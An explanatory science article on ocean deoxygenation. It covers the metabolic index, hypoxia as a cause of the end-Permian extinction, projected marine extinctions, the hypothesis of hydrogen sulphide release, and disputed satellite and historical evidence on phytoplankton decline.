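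Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, measure this with the metabolic index, the ratio of oxygen supply to resting demand that Oschlies also used for the deep sea:

Φ = *A*₀ × pO₂ / e^(−(*E*₀ / *k*) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*₀))

Here Φ is the index, pO₂ is the partial pressure of oxygen in the water, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *T*₀ is a fixed reference temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. For each species, 1/*A*₀ is the lowest oxygen pressure at which the animal can survive at rest at the reference temperature, and *E*₀ sets how steeply that minimum rises with warming. Laboratory experiments on 61 living species, mostly crustaceans and fishes, give averages of about 4.5 kilopascals for 1/*A*₀ and 0.4 electronvolts for *E*₀. By comparison, surface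 water has an oxygen pressure of about 21 kilopascals.

An index of 1 means an animal has only enough oxygen to stay alive at rest. Feeding, breeding and escaping predators take about 1.5 to 7 times as much energy as resting, so each species needs an index in that range to maintain a population.

Suppose a species with the average *E*₀ lives at 15°C, where its index is 4, and needs an index of 3. If the water warms to 20°C and its oxygen pressure stays the same, the new index is:

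4 × e^((0.4 / 0.0000862) × (1/293 − 1/288)) = 4 × 0.76 = 3.04

The species can just about stay. A 10 per cent fall in oxygen pressure without warming would also be tolerable, lowering the index only to 3.6. Warming and oxygen loss together lower it to 2.7, and the species can no longer live there. For a very heat-sensitive species, with an *E*₀ of 1, the warming alone would halve the index to 2.

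The formula uses oxygen pressure because pressure drives oxygen into gills. Surface water holds less oxygen as it warms, but its oxygen pressure hardly changes because it stays in balance with the air. Near the surface, the index therefore falls mainly because animals need more oxygen, while in deeper water weaker ventilation also lowers the supply.

### The end-Permian extinction

The extinction at the end of the Permian period killed an estimated 80 to 96 per cent of marine animal species. It coincided with enormous volcanic eruptions in what is now Siberia. Penn and colleagues used a climate model with the continents of that time, raised its greenhouse gases in a single step and held them at that level for 3,000 years. They chose a step large enough to warm the tropical sea by about 11°C, the warming indicated by oxygen isotopes in small fossils.

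In the simulation, the overturning circulation slowed by more than 80 per cent and was weakest after about 300 years. The ocean lost 76 per cent of its oxygen, and the anoxic share of the seafloor rose from 0.1 to about 40 per cent. Uranium isotopes in limestone suggest a similar spread of anoxia, which supports the result because the team had calibrated the model with temperature, not uranium data.

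The researchers then filled the simulated ocean with imaginary animals whose traits matched the range found in living species. An animal with average traits lost more than 90 per cent of its habitat in the top 1,000 metres. The model predicted more extinctions towards the poles than in the tropics. Tropical animals already lived in warm water with little oxygen, and such conditions spread, while animals adapted to cold, oxygen-rich water had no suitable habitat left.

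Fossils show the same pattern. About 65 per cent of marine genera died out worldwide, and at least 75 per cent outside the tropics. Many more genera vanished from particular regions than from the whole world. The model accounts for about 72 per cent of these regional losses, or 53 to 92 per cent allowing for differences between regions.

The pattern across latitudes is the strongest part of this evidence, because it held regardless of how much habitat the team assumed a species could lose before dying out. Other proposed causes should have hit tropical species hardest. Plankton growth fell by about 40 per cent in the simulation, mostly in the tropics. Acidification, caused by carbon dioxide dissolving in the sea, should also have done the most harm there, since the species least able to tolerate acidified water would have lived in the tropics and had no refuge. The match in overall severity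 is weaker evidence because it depends on how deep the fossil animals lived and on the assumption that Permian animals had much the same range of oxygen needs as modern ones.

Benton (2018), in *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions*, doubts that hypoxia drove the extinction, because the air holds so much oxygen that its level changes only over millions of years, which gives animals time to adapt. This is a good objection for life on land but a weaker one for the sea, where oxygen at depth can run out within centuries when circulation slows. Benton accepts that anoxic, sulphide-rich water killed animals on the seabed, while lethal heat killed plankton above. He describes a model in which heat from above and anoxia from below left animals outside the tropics with as little as a tenth of their normal depth range.

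### Projected extinctions by 2300

Penn and Deutsch later applied the same method to the future in *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming* (2022). An earlier version appears in Penn's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Biosphere Impacts of Ocean Hypoxia in a Warming Climate*. It uses 12 climate models and two emissions paths: a high path, on which emissions keep accelerating throughout the century, and a low path, on which they start falling in 2020.

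The thesis also tests two extreme assumptions about movement. In one, animals occupy any newly suitable water at once, and a species dies out after losing half its habitat. In the other, animals can't move into new water, and a species dies out after losing 70 per cent. Penn chose both thresholds so that the method would reproduce the end-Permian losses, so any comparison between the projections and that extinction partly reflects this choice.

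On the high path, the top 500 metres of the ocean warm by 5 to 11°C by 2300. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review by Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues including Penn and Deutsch, reports that the number of marine species could then fall to 65 per cent of today's. On the low path, the upper ocean warms by about 1°C. In *Mass extinction in oceans can be avoided by curbing fossil fuels* (Welch, 2022), Deutsch says that about 5 per cent of species might be lost with rapid emissions cuts, and 10 per cent at 2°C of global warming.

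Today, 9 to 14 per cent of the roughly 10,000 marine species that conservation scientists have assessed are at risk of extinction from all causes. According to Princeton University's *Unchecked global emissions on track to initiate mass extinction of marine life*, climate change affects 45 per cent of the species at risk but ranks fifth among the threats, behind overfishing, transport, urban development and pollution. On the high-emissions path, climate change would rival all present threats combined near the end of the century.

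The highest projections are the least likely because they assume very high emissions. In *A stark future for ocean life*, a commentary published with the 2022 study, Pinsky and Fredston point out that the method extends traits from a few dozen species to all marine life. They add that researchers have little data on how much habitat a species can lose before going extinct, because most known marine extinctions came from overexploitation. Neither assumption about movement is realistic, so the truth probably lies between them.

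The method may also miss some losses because it leaves out acidification and the collapse of species whose prey or hosts disappear. In a separate projection, Boyce (2022) rates almost 90 per cent of about 25,000 marine species at high or critical risk if emissions stay high. That is much higher than 35 per cent, but it measures exposure to harmful conditions and isn't a forecast of extinction. None of these figures shows how much fish would be left to catch, since the surviving species could become more or less abundant.

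### How hydrogen sulphide builds up

Microbes use sulphate only when they run low on the oxidants that yield more energy: oxygen, then nitrate, then manganese and iron minerals. Seawater holds more than a hundred times as much sulphate as oxygen, so the supply practically never runs out. Microbes that use sulphate release hydrogen sulphide, and iron removes some of it. When they produce the gas faster than iron can remove it, it builds up and the water becomes euxinic.

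In a euxinic sea, the sulphide-rich water lies below oxygenated water, and the boundary between them is called the chemocline. Hydrogen sulphide rising from below meets oxygen mixing down from above, and the two react:

H₂S + 2O₂ → SO₄²⁻ + 2H⁺

In the Black Sea, hydrogen sulphide stays in the depths because oxygen destroys it as it rises. Kump, Pavlov and Arthur (2005), in *Massive release of hydrogen sulfide to the surface ocean and atmosphere*, calculated that above a certain concentration in the deep water, the gas would arrive faster than the air could supply oxygen to destroy it, and the chemocline would rise abruptly to the surface.

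The limit can be roughly estimated from how fast the air resupplies oxygen. With ordinary winds, the air can replace the oxygen in about 3 metres of surface water a day. At 20°C that is about 0.7 moles of oxygen per square metre, enough to destroy 0.35 moles of hydrogen sulphide. Where deep water rises at a metre a day, which is modest for coastal upwelling, the limit is therefore about 340 micromoles of hydrogen sulphide per kilogram of water. At ten metres a day, which strong upwelling can reach, it is only about 34. Across most of the open ocean, deep water rises far more slowly and the limit is many times higher.

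The deep Black Sea already holds roughly 400 micromoles of hydrogen sulphide per kilogram, but its water rises far too slowly for the gas to escape. Even 340 would be hard to reach in the open ocean. Decaying matter would have to use up the 320 micromoles of oxygen that sinking water brings and then produce 340 of hydrogen sulphide, each equivalent to using two more of oxygen, for a total demand of 1,000. At 150 molecules of oxygen per atom of phosphorus, that would take about three times as much phosphate as deep water contains today, with phytoplankton using all of it. A coast with strong upwelling could reach the concentration at which the gas escapes with much less phosphate, because that concentration is lower there and currents repeatedly return the same nutrients. Lower oxygen in the air would also reduce the concentration needed, and *Hydrogen Sulfide Release from the End-Permian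 Ocean* (Meyer, Kump and Ridgwell, 2006) includes this among the conditions that favoured euxinia at the time.

### Whether the gas poisoned life on land

Kump, Meyer and Ridgwell (2006) argue in *Hydrogen Sulfide as a Link Between Marine and Terrestrial Extinction* that anoxia explains the deaths at sea but not the disaster on land at about the same time. They hypothesise that hydrogen sulphide gas escaping from the sea connected the two.

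Kump, Pavlov and Arthur estimated that the sea could have released more than 2,000 times as much hydrogen sulphide as volcanoes do today. They put this into a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. In lecture slides, Kump (2014) describes 1,000-year runs with today's level of oxygen. Sunlight creates hydroxyl, a short-lived and very reactive molecule that normally removes hydrogen sulphide from the air within days. A large enough release would use up the hydroxyl, and hydrogen sulphide would accumulate. In the model, it probably reached toxic levels, methane, which hydroxyl also removes, rose above 100 parts per million, some fifty times today's level, and the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was destroyed.

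The ozone result has not held up. *End-Permian ozone shield unaffected by oceanic hydrogen sulphide and methane releases* (2008) repeated the test with a two-dimensional model, which also simulates how air moves between latitudes. In the model, the ozone layer stayed intact even after massive releases of hydrogen sulphide and methane. Hydrogen sulphide could still have poisoned life near the coasts where it escaped.

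Meyer and colleagues cite chemical remains of organisms as some evidence that hydrogen sulphide reached sunlit water near the surface of the Permian ocean. It is much less certain whether the gas then entered the air in harmful amounts.

The hypothesis also fits poorly with evidence from other events. Kump, Pavlov and Arthur proposed the same mechanism for the Late Devonian extinction, about 372 million years ago, and for an anoxic event in the Cretaceous period, about 94 million years ago. But *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) reports that life on land stayed comparatively resilient during the oceanic anoxic events. If such events regularly released enough gas to poison the land, fossils of land plants and animals should show the damage.

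The timing is also a problem. Raia and colleagues cite evidence that vegetation and soils began to fail before the marine extinction, so gas from the dying sea could not have started their decline. Land animals seem to have died out later than marine ones, so the gas might still have added to their losses.

The eruptions themselves offer several other explanations for the deaths on land:

- **Heat.** Benton cites temperatures of 32 to 35°C at the equator just after the extinction, and up to 40°C later. Few plants survive above 40°C, and land animals shifted 10 to 15 degrees of latitude towards the poles.
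- **Drought.** Deserts spread, and in South Africa palaeontologists have found groups of skeletons that seem to have gathered around a shrinking water hole.
- **Acid rain.** Sulphur dioxide from the volcanoes would have killed plants and left soils bare. Coarse sediment, a sign of rapid erosion, appears in many places at exactly this time.
- **Ultraviolet light.** Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Dying in the sun*, analysed about 800 pollen grains from Tibet and found that plants had made more of the compounds that protect them from ultraviolet light. The increase coincided with a spike in mercury, which links the ozone damage to volcanic eruptions instead of gas from the sea.

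When Benton wrote his review, nobody had ranked these causes by comparing victims and survivors on land, as researchers have done for the sea. The evidence is most direct for heat and drought, which are enough to explain severe losses without any gas from the ocean.

### How the events compare

The end-Triassic extinction, 201 million years ago, and the Palaeocene–Eocene warming, 56 million years ago, also involved massive volcanism and rapid warming. The table compares them with the end-Permian extinction and the Cretaceous anoxic event. Estimates of carbon release are very uncertain, especially for the end-Triassic and Cretaceous events.

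| Event | Losses at sea | Losses on land | Duration | Carbon released, in billions of tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Permian, 252 million years ago | 80 to 96% of species | About 70% of vertebrate families | Marine extinction over roughly 60,000 years | Probably tens of thousands |
| End-Triassic, 201 million years ago | Very severe, among the five largest extinctions | Severe, including many large reptiles | Probably tens of thousands of years | Probably thousands to tens of thousands |
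| Cretaceous anoxic event, 94 million years ago | Moderate, perhaps a quarter of genera by older counts | Few known | Anoxia for about half a million years or longer | Poorly known |
| Palaeocene–Eocene warming, 56 million years ago | 30 to 50% of deep-sea foraminifera species living on the seabed, but few other extinctions | Modest, though many mammals became smaller | Under 200,000 years | About 3,000 to more than 10,000 |

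*Centennial scale sequences of environmental deterioration preceded the end-Permian mass extinction* is the source of the figures for vertebrate families and for the length of the marine extinction. Foraminifera are single-celled organisms, many of which build shells. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, long after the Cretaceous anoxic event.

The extent of anoxia does not reliably predict how many species died. At the end of the Triassic, fully anoxic conditions did not develop until 200,000 to 250,000 years after the extinction, according to Raia and colleagues. The Cretaceous event left black shale across large ocean basins, but far fewer species died out, possibly because the ocean was already warm and most of its animals had the traits that animals had needed to survive the end-Permian extinction. Heat, acidification and the speed of change probably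 mattered as much as the area of anoxic water.

### Warm periods when the tropics kept their oxygen

During the Palaeocene–Eocene warming of 5 to 8°C, the ocean lost oxygen overall, but oxygen seems to have risen in part of the tropics. The evidence comes from nitrogen in the fossil shells of foraminifera from the tropical North Pacific. Microbes in water with almost no oxygen use nitrate containing the lighter isotope of nitrogen more readily, which leaves heavier nitrate for plankton to take up. Shells from the warming contain less of the heavier isotope, which suggests that the oxygen minimum zone shrank. Some foraminifera also grew larger, as they might with more oxygen. This evidence is indirect and covers only one region.

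In the simulation by Penn and colleagues, oxygen almost disappeared from the deep sea, and water at high latitudes became anoxic at depths as shallow as 150 metres. But in the tropical thermocline, oxygen fell only slightly and in places rose. As the surface layers stabilised, phytoplankton at high latitudes got more light and used up more of the nutrients there. Those nutrients sank into the deep sea with the dead cells instead of flowing towards the tropics. Tropical phytoplankton then grew less, which left animals there with less food. Less dead matter also sank, so microbes used less oxygen.

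The ocean was also well oxygenated during the longer Cenozoic warm periods, but this does not show that warming itself is harmless to animals. In the end-Permian simulation, oxygen loss in the tropics was mild, but a mass extinction still occurred there because heat alone drove most tropical species out of their habitats.

### What the past can show about a future without such eruptions

People are probably releasing carbon faster than volcanoes did during the Palaeocene–Eocene warming or the end-Permian extinction. Fossil fuels add about 10 billion tonnes of carbon to the air each year. Estimates for the Palaeocene–Eocene are around 1 billion tonnes a year or less, and those for the end-Permian are mostly below the present rate. Faster emissions give the deep sea and weathering rocks less time to absorb carbon dioxide, and animals less time to move or adapt.

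The total amount of carbon released also matters, and this comparison is more reassuring. The high-emissions scenario that Oschlies and colleagues ran to the year 8000 releases 5,100 billion tonnes, which is within the range for the Palaeocene–Eocene warming and far below most estimates for the end-Permian. The Siberian eruptions also lasted at least 900,000 years and released sulphur and toxic metals as well as carbon. Penn and colleagues' 2018 study held greenhouse gases at their peak for 3,000 years, whereas carbon dioxide would slowly fall after people stopped emitting it. The study estimated that by 2300, high emissions would cause 35 to 50 per cent of the upper-ocean warming needed to explain most of the end-Permian extinction.

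Modern conditions could make warming more or less harmful than it was in the past. Today's cold polar seas hold many species that warming could leave without a refuge. But the modern seabed also has thick deposits of calcium carbonate from plankton shells, which neutralise acid over thousands of years and were probably much scarcer in the Permian deep sea. Farms, cities and fishing also put species under pressure that no earlier warming involved. For this reason, Raia and colleagues think that extinction on land could exceed anything seen in past warm episodes, but heat and lost habitat would cause it, not low oxygen in the sea.

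Rocks provide little evidence of how quickly the damage would come. The estimated length of the end-Permian marine extinction is uncertain by 48,000 years either way, almost 200 times the period since the Industrial Revolution began. Geologists therefore can't tell whether most species died within a few centuries or over tens of thousands of years.

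## Whether phytoplankton are declining

The ocean's surface has warmed by roughly 1°C, far less than it did at the end of the Permian, and the changes in phytoplankton so far are small enough that researchers disagree about their size. Most satellite studies find that the amount of organic matter phytoplankton make each year has fallen by roughly 1 to 3 per cent per decade since around 2000. At some sites, though, a different method of calculation gives an increase instead.

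### How warming can harm phytoplankton or help them

Sinking cells carry nutrients out of the sunlit layer, and phytoplankton depend on mixing and currents to bring them back up. Warming strengthens stratification, which hinders this. According to *Genomic-to-space measurements reveal large-scale ocean nutrient stress*, the sea surface warmed across 89 per cent of the ocean between 2002 and 2021, typically by 0.43°C.

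Weaker mixing has opposite effects in warm and cold seas. Tropical and subtropical phytoplankton have plenty of light but few nutrients, so weaker mixing harms them by bringing up fewer nutrients. In cold seas, winter storms carry cells down into the dark, so shallower mixing can give them more light. Silsbe, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Global declines in net primary production in the ocean color era*, found that the effect reverses at an average surface temperature of about 15°C. Production has mostly fallen in warmer water and risen in colder water, although many of the increases are not statistically significant.

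Heat can also harm cells directly. *Prochlorococcus*, a cyanobacterium that lives in warm, nutrient-poor water, is the smallest and most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea. Ribalet and colleagues (2025) measured its cells from ships in the tropical and subtropical Pacific for a decade with a flow cytometer, which counts and sizes cells as they pass through a laser beam. The cells divided faster as the water warmed to about 28°C, and much more slowly above that. *Microbial community dynamics over large spatial and environmental gradients* cites the team's projection that future warming could reduce *Prochlorococcus* in tropical waters by 17 to 51 per cent, depending on whether warming is moderate or high. Adding hypothetical heat-tolerant strains to the team's model offset only part of the loss.

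*Microbial community dynamics over large spatial and environmental gradients* supports the idea of a limit with samples from a different subtropical basin, where *Prochlorococcus* became more abundant with temperature up to a point and then less abundant. But *Synechococcus*, a related and somewhat larger cyanobacterium, was more abundant in the warmest water. It could replace some of the lost cells, so if *Prochlorococcus* fell by 17 to 51 per cent, phytoplankton as a whole would fall by less.

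Warming can also help phytoplankton. It speeds up the enzymes that fix carbon, up to a limit that differs between species. It also speeds up decay near the surface, which returns nutrients to sunlit water sooner. Warming lengthens the growing season too. *Global Drivers of Phytoplankton Phenology Trends* used more than two decades of satellite data and found that blooms start earlier, end later and last longer in many parts of the ocean. A computer model reproduced these trends with a warming climate but showed none with a constant one.

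Near the poles, retreating sea ice lets in more light. *研究揭示高纬水华不对称延长致叶绿素累积失衡* (Zhu, 2026) describes a Chinese-led study of blooms between 2007 and 2022. North of 50°N, the growing phase of a bloom lengthened by 2.3 to 5.5 days per decade and the fading phase by 5.7 to 6.2 days. Most of the extra days come as the bloom fades, so the longer season adds less food than its length suggests. Still, Arctic production rose by 18.5 per cent between 2003 and 2022, according to Frolova and colleagues, cited in *Decline in satellite-derived primary production in the north-east Atlantic* (Tilstone and Land, 2026).

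### How scientists measure phytoplankton

The oldest method measures how clear the water is. A sailor lowers a white disc, called a Secchi disc, and notes the depth at which it disappears from view. Phytoplankton cloud the water, so a shallow reading suggests many cells. A standard formula converts the depth *D*, in metres, into chlorophyll, the green pigment that phytoplankton use to capture light:

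chlorophyll (milligrams per cubic metre) = 457 × *D*^(−2.37)

A disc that disappears at 20 metres indicates about 0.38 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre, and one that disappears at 30 metres indicates about 0.14. Reading 21 metres instead of 20 lowers the estimate by 11 per cent. Mud and dissolved organic matter also cloud the water, and a single formula cannot account for how their amounts vary from sea to sea.

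Chemical analysis of water samples measures chlorophyll much more directly, but ships rarely visit most of the ocean. The longest consistent ship record comes from the Continuous Plankton Recorder, a device that merchant ships have towed since 1931. Water flows through a moving band of silk, and analysts compare the silk's greenness with a colour chart. The mesh is 270 micrometres wide, so most phytoplankton cells pass through, although some small ones stick to the silk.

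Satellites have recorded the colour of the whole ocean continuously since 1997. Chlorophyll absorbs blue light, so water with more of it looks greener. Satellites cover far more area than ships, but they detect only the top few metres of water. *Declining ocean greenness and phytoplankton blooms in low to mid-latitudes* (Hong, Long and colleagues, 2025) notes that clouds, glare and awkward viewing angles can remove up to 70 per cent of the readings from one widely used instrument. Mud near coasts also makes it harder to estimate chlorophyll from colour.

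Drifting floats like those that measure oxygen fill some of these gaps, because they can also measure chlorophyll, even under cloud. In much of the ocean, chlorophyll is most concentrated tens of metres down, where satellites cannot detect it. There are too few floats to map the ocean alone, so researchers mostly use them to check or extend the satellite record. The Chinese-led team did this for blooms at high latitudes, where it also used a satellite laser that works when the sun is too low for ordinary instruments.

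With all of these methods, researchers calculate primary production from chlorophyll or ocean colour, sunlight and other conditions rather than measuring it directly, and the result depends on the formula they choose.

### Why chlorophyll can fall when biomass does not

Chlorophyll is an indirect measure of biomass, the total mass of living cells, because the amount in each cell can change. A cell short of nutrients cannot use all the energy it captures, so it makes less chlorophyll. A cell in bright light needs less chlorophyll to capture the same energy. If cells went from 1 gram of chlorophyll per 50 grams of carbon to 1 gram per 60, chlorophyll would fall by 17 per cent without any loss of biomass.

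Silsbe and colleagues found evidence of such a change in satellite data from 1997 to 2022. They estimated pigment from the light that phytoplankton absorb, and biomass from the light that particles scatter back towards the satellite. Absorption by pigment fell significantly in 36 per cent of the ocean. Biomass fell significantly in only 17 per cent of the ocean, by about 2 per cent per decade, and rose in 6 per cent, by about 4 per cent per decade. They conclude that the ocean now contains about as many phytoplankton as before, but with less pigment.

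Whether production fell as well is a harder question. Silsbe and colleagues calculated it as:

production = sunlight × share of light that phytoplankton absorb × efficiency

The efficiency is the amount of carbon that cells fix for each unit of light they absorb. Field measurements and laboratory cultures suggest that it varies little. If so, cells that absorb less light produce less. The calculated growth rate of phytoplankton also fell, by about 11 per cent per decade in the areas where the change was significant. But this adds little independent evidence, because the growth rate is production divided by biomass, and biomass barely changed. The conclusion that production fell would be too strong if cells had less pigment because they were getting more light and used the light they absorbed more efficiently.

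### The dispute over a century of decline

The most famous claim of a global decline came from *Global phytoplankton decline over the past century*, published in *Nature* in 2010 by Boyce, Lewis and Worm of Dalhousie University in Canada. To cover the years before satellites, they combined Secchi readings, which begin in 1899, with chlorophyll measurements from ships. They estimated that phytoplankton had declined each year by about 1 per cent of the global median. The university's *Phytoplankton in retreat* (2010) reported declines in eight of ten ocean regions. News reports such as The Week's *Is ocean life being wiped out?* put the loss since 1950 at 40 per cent.

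Three groups of critics replied in *Nature* the following year, and two of them blamed the reported decline on the mixture of data. Nearly all the early measurements came from Secchi discs and most of the later ones from water samples. If Secchi readings give higher values for the same water, chlorophyll will seem to fall as the discs go out of use.

In *Does blending of chlorophyll data bias temporal trend?*, Mackas (2011) tested this with an imaginary ocean in which chlorophyll stayed constant. He set the true value at 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre, which the formula used by Boyce and colleagues would estimate as 0.716 from a Secchi disc reading. He then spread the two values over the years in the same proportions as the two kinds of measurement in the real data. This produced an apparent decline of about 0.5 per cent a year, half of the reported trend.

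Rykaczewski and Dunne (2011), in *A measured look at ocean chlorophyll trends*, ran a more detailed version of the test. They sampled an unchanging satellite map of average chlorophyll at the places and times of about 452,000 real measurements, and raised the values for Secchi readings by the bias in the original study, typically about 35 per cent. Chlorophyll then appeared to decline in 81 per cent of the map's squares, at about the rate Boyce and colleagues had reported. They concluded that much of the reported decline, possibly all of it, came from the change in method.

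The third objection was that other records showed phytoplankton increasing. McQuatters-Gollop, Reid and colleagues (2011), in *Is there a decline in marine phytoplankton?*, showed that the colour index of the Continuous Plankton Recorder had risen in most of the North Atlantic between 1946 and 2008. Records of 20 to 50 years from stations near Hawaii, Bermuda and California also showed increases. When they left out the Secchi data, the trend became positive in five regions of the Atlantic and Pacific.

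In their reply, Boyce, Lewis and Worm accepted that some bias was possible but defended their finding of a decline. When they applied the correction Mackas had proposed, the share of map squares with a decline fell from 59 to 53 per cent, but the trend did not change direction in any region. They argued that Rykaczewski and Dunne had used the wrong statistical fit, and that the right one makes Secchi estimates lower than ship measurements on average. When they used ship samples alone, the trend became positive in only two regions. They also pointed out that the plankton recorder misses most small cells and samples almost entirely north of 40°N.

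The correction weakened the result more than the reply suggests. In an ocean with no trend, chance would produce declines in about half of the squares, so declines in 53 per cent of them are weak evidence of a worldwide fall. The decline in most of the large regions was better evidence, but it still depended on comparing old Secchi readings with modern samples.

Boyce and other researchers later repeated the analysis in *Estimating global chlorophyll changes over the past century* (2014), using recalibrated data from 1890 to 2010 and several statistical models. Chlorophyll declined significantly over 62 per cent of the ocean area that had data and in 8 of 11 large regions. This makes some decline over the century more likely than not, but it does not make the original rate credible. Satellite records, which began near the end of the period covered by the 2010 study, show chlorophyll changing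 far more slowly than 1 per cent a year.

### What satellites have shown since 1997

Silsbe and colleagues report the largest recent decline. They estimate that phytoplankton fixed an average of 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year between 1997 and 2022, and that this fell by 1.8 billion tonnes per decade, or 7.4 per cent over the period. It fell significantly in 48 per cent of the ocean, mostly in the tropics and subtropics, and rose significantly in 4 per cent. They think the ocean's production of oxygen has probably fallen too, though that has little effect on the amount of oxygen in the air.

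Their method doesn't use sea temperature as an input, so any link between warming and production comes from the data. The main pattern they found, a decline that grows stronger towards the equator, follows global sea temperature fairly closely, but it accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in production. Natural cycles also affect the trend. The decline reversed between 2018 and 2021, partly because of a swing in the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow natural change in the temperature of the North Pacific.

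Hong and colleagues studied chlorophyll between 45°N and 45°S from 2001 to 2023. To fill gaps in satellite coverage, they trained a neural network on satellite and float data and on environmental conditions that affect growth, and used it to estimate chlorophyll daily on a quarter-degree grid. Chlorophyll fell by 0.00035 milligrams per cubic metre a year from an average of about 0.25, or around 3 per cent over the period. It fell significantly in 32 per cent of the area and rose in 18 per cent.

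Hong and colleagues describe the decline near coasts as twice as steep, at 0.00073 milligrams a year, but coastal water contains about twice as much chlorophyll, so the percentage loss is about the same. Short periods of very high chlorophyll, which usually indicate blooms, became 1.8 per cent less frequent each year near coasts. Three other recent studies found more blooms worldwide. Hong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to gaps in the satellite data that those studies used, but they filled those gaps with estimates. Their network also relies on environmental conditions, so the close match they found between warming and falling chlorophyll may partly reflect how they built it.

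Production in the same area fell by 0.09 per cent a year, with a margin of error almost as large as the trend. That is less than a third of the rate that Silsbe and colleagues found for the whole ocean. The difference in area does not explain the gap, because most of the increases that Silsbe and colleagues found lie near the poles, outside the area that Hong and colleagues studied. The formula used to calculate production is a more likely cause. Tilstone and Land note that the one Hong and colleagues used has a large known bias. They also cite a comparison at four ocean stations, in which production rose or fell depending on which of five formulas was used.

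The table compares these estimates with the Arctic result and two other global studies that Tilstone and Land cite, one by Gregg and Rousseaux and one by Kulk and colleagues. Some of the per-decade rates are converted from annual or total changes.

| Study | Area and period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce, Lewis and Worm | Global, 1899–2008 | Chlorophyll | About −10% of the median per decade |
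| Silsbe and colleagues | Global, 1997–2022 | Production | About −3% per decade |
| Gregg and Rousseaux | Global, 1998–2015 | Production | −2.1% per decade |
| Kulk and colleagues | Global, 1998–2018 | Production | Up until 2003, down from 2011 to 2015, with no significant change overall |
| Hong and colleagues | 45°N to 45°S, 2001–2023 | Chlorophyll | About −1.4% per decade |
| Hong and colleagues | 45°N to 45°S, 2001–2023 | Production | About −0.9% per decade |
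| Frolova and colleagues | Arctic, 2003–2022 | Production | About +9% per decade |

The studies agree more on where phytoplankton are changing than on how fast. *Greener green and bluer blue* (Zhao, Manizza and colleagues, 2025; summarised by Leibach) also found that the ocean grew greener towards the poles over two decades. It found a persistent decline near the equator, where many poorer countries depend on fish.

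A trend caused by people is still hard to separate from natural variation. Henson and colleagues estimated in 2010 that this would take about 40 years of satellite data, and the continuous record is not yet 30 years long. Changes in the ocean's colour may be easier to detect. Silsbe and colleagues cite evidence that the colour of more than half of the ocean has already changed significantly, but colour depends on dissolved matter and the mix of species as well as on the amount of phytoplankton.

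### The north-east Atlantic

In the seas around Britain, the trend in phytoplankton production depends on the years and places that researchers choose. Tilstone and Land used satellite data to calculate production from September 1997 to December 2018 between 48°N and 60°N, an area that includes the North Sea, the Irish Sea and the English Channel. Production from March to October rose until 2003, fell until 2013 and then stayed roughly level. Plymouth Marine Laboratory (2026), where both scientists work, announced that production had declined steadily across much of the region, but did not mention that it had been roughly level since 2013.

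Tilstone and Land divided the area into 11 regions and report a significant decline in most of them, with an increase in the Celtic Sea. But the trend they fitted for the whole area is −0.0009 a year with a standard error of 0.0013, and the standard error is also larger than the trend in almost every region, so these trends would not normally count as significant. The rise and fall are probably real, but the evidence for a lasting decline is weak. Temperature explained only 15 per cent of the variation across the whole area. Temperature and the depth of mixing together explained up to 45 per cent in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

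Stronger evidence comes from a University of Plymouth study that combined 23 sets of plankton data with satellite records. Environmental News Network's *Decline in Plankton Across North East Atlantic Sends Stark Warning* reports that plankton abundance has fallen over six decades across large areas between Portugal and Norway. McQuatters-Gollop, who led the 2011 objection based on rising plankton in the North Atlantic, also led this study. The two results can both be true, since the earlier one used the greenness of the recorder's silk up to 2008, while the newer one covers different years and draws on many kinds of plankton data.

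### Blooms that satellites miss

Trends in yearly averages can hide extremes. Animals that hatch in time for the spring bloom may starve if it fails, even in a year when total production is normal. Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *Scientists get a clearer picture of phytoplankton sustaining ocean food webs* (2026) describes how Lovenduski, Clow and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder and the National Center for Atmospheric Research studied how many such extremes satellites can detect. They put a virtual satellite into a computer model of the Earth and, to match a real one, kept it from measuring chlorophyll under clouds or sea ice or when the sun was low. They then compared its readings with the chlorophyll in the model.

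The virtual satellite missed many of the extremes, so a lack of extremes in satellite records is poor evidence that none occurred. The experiment cannot show how often real blooms fail, because its blooms were simulated. Missing data can also distort trends. Tilstone and Land point out that if a productive area becomes less cloudy over the years, satellites record more of its blooms and production seems to rise.

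*Anomalously Low New Production in the Northeast Atlantic During Spring 2024* (Painter, 2026) describes a research cruise south-west of Ireland that found a large area of water with unusually little chlorophyll when the spring bloom should have been near its peak. The paper examines whether weak mixing the previous winter, linked to unusual warmth, was the cause. However, warm spells do not always reduce growth. *Multidecadal changes in the North Atlantic bloom phenology driven by temperature extremes* (2026) found that between 1998 and 2024, marine heatwaves in spring tended to raise production across the North Atlantic, while those in summer lowered it in the south.

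### Projections to 2100

On average, climate models project a small fall in primary production, but some project no fall. Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2020) compared the CMIP6 models and found that, with very high emissions, production at the end of this century would be 3 per cent lower on average than in the late nineteenth century. The standard deviation between models was 9 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of the average spans a 12 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. With low emissions, the average fall was 0.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

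The previous generation of models projected a larger and more consistent fall in production. In a comparison by Bopp and colleagues (2013), the average fall between the 1990s and the 2090s under very high emissions was 8.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. Newer models have therefore not narrowed the range.

The models disagree because production depends on several opposing effects, and a small change in any of them can reverse the direction of the net change. Most models simulate less nutrient supply to the surface, but they differ in how much warmth speeds up growth and nutrient recycling, how quickly small animals eat the extra cells, and how much nitrogen cyanobacteria take from the air. Many models also let growth keep rising with temperature, without a limit like the one Ribalet and colleagues found for *Prochlorococcus*. Adding such a limit would lower simulated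 production in the tropics unless other species took over.

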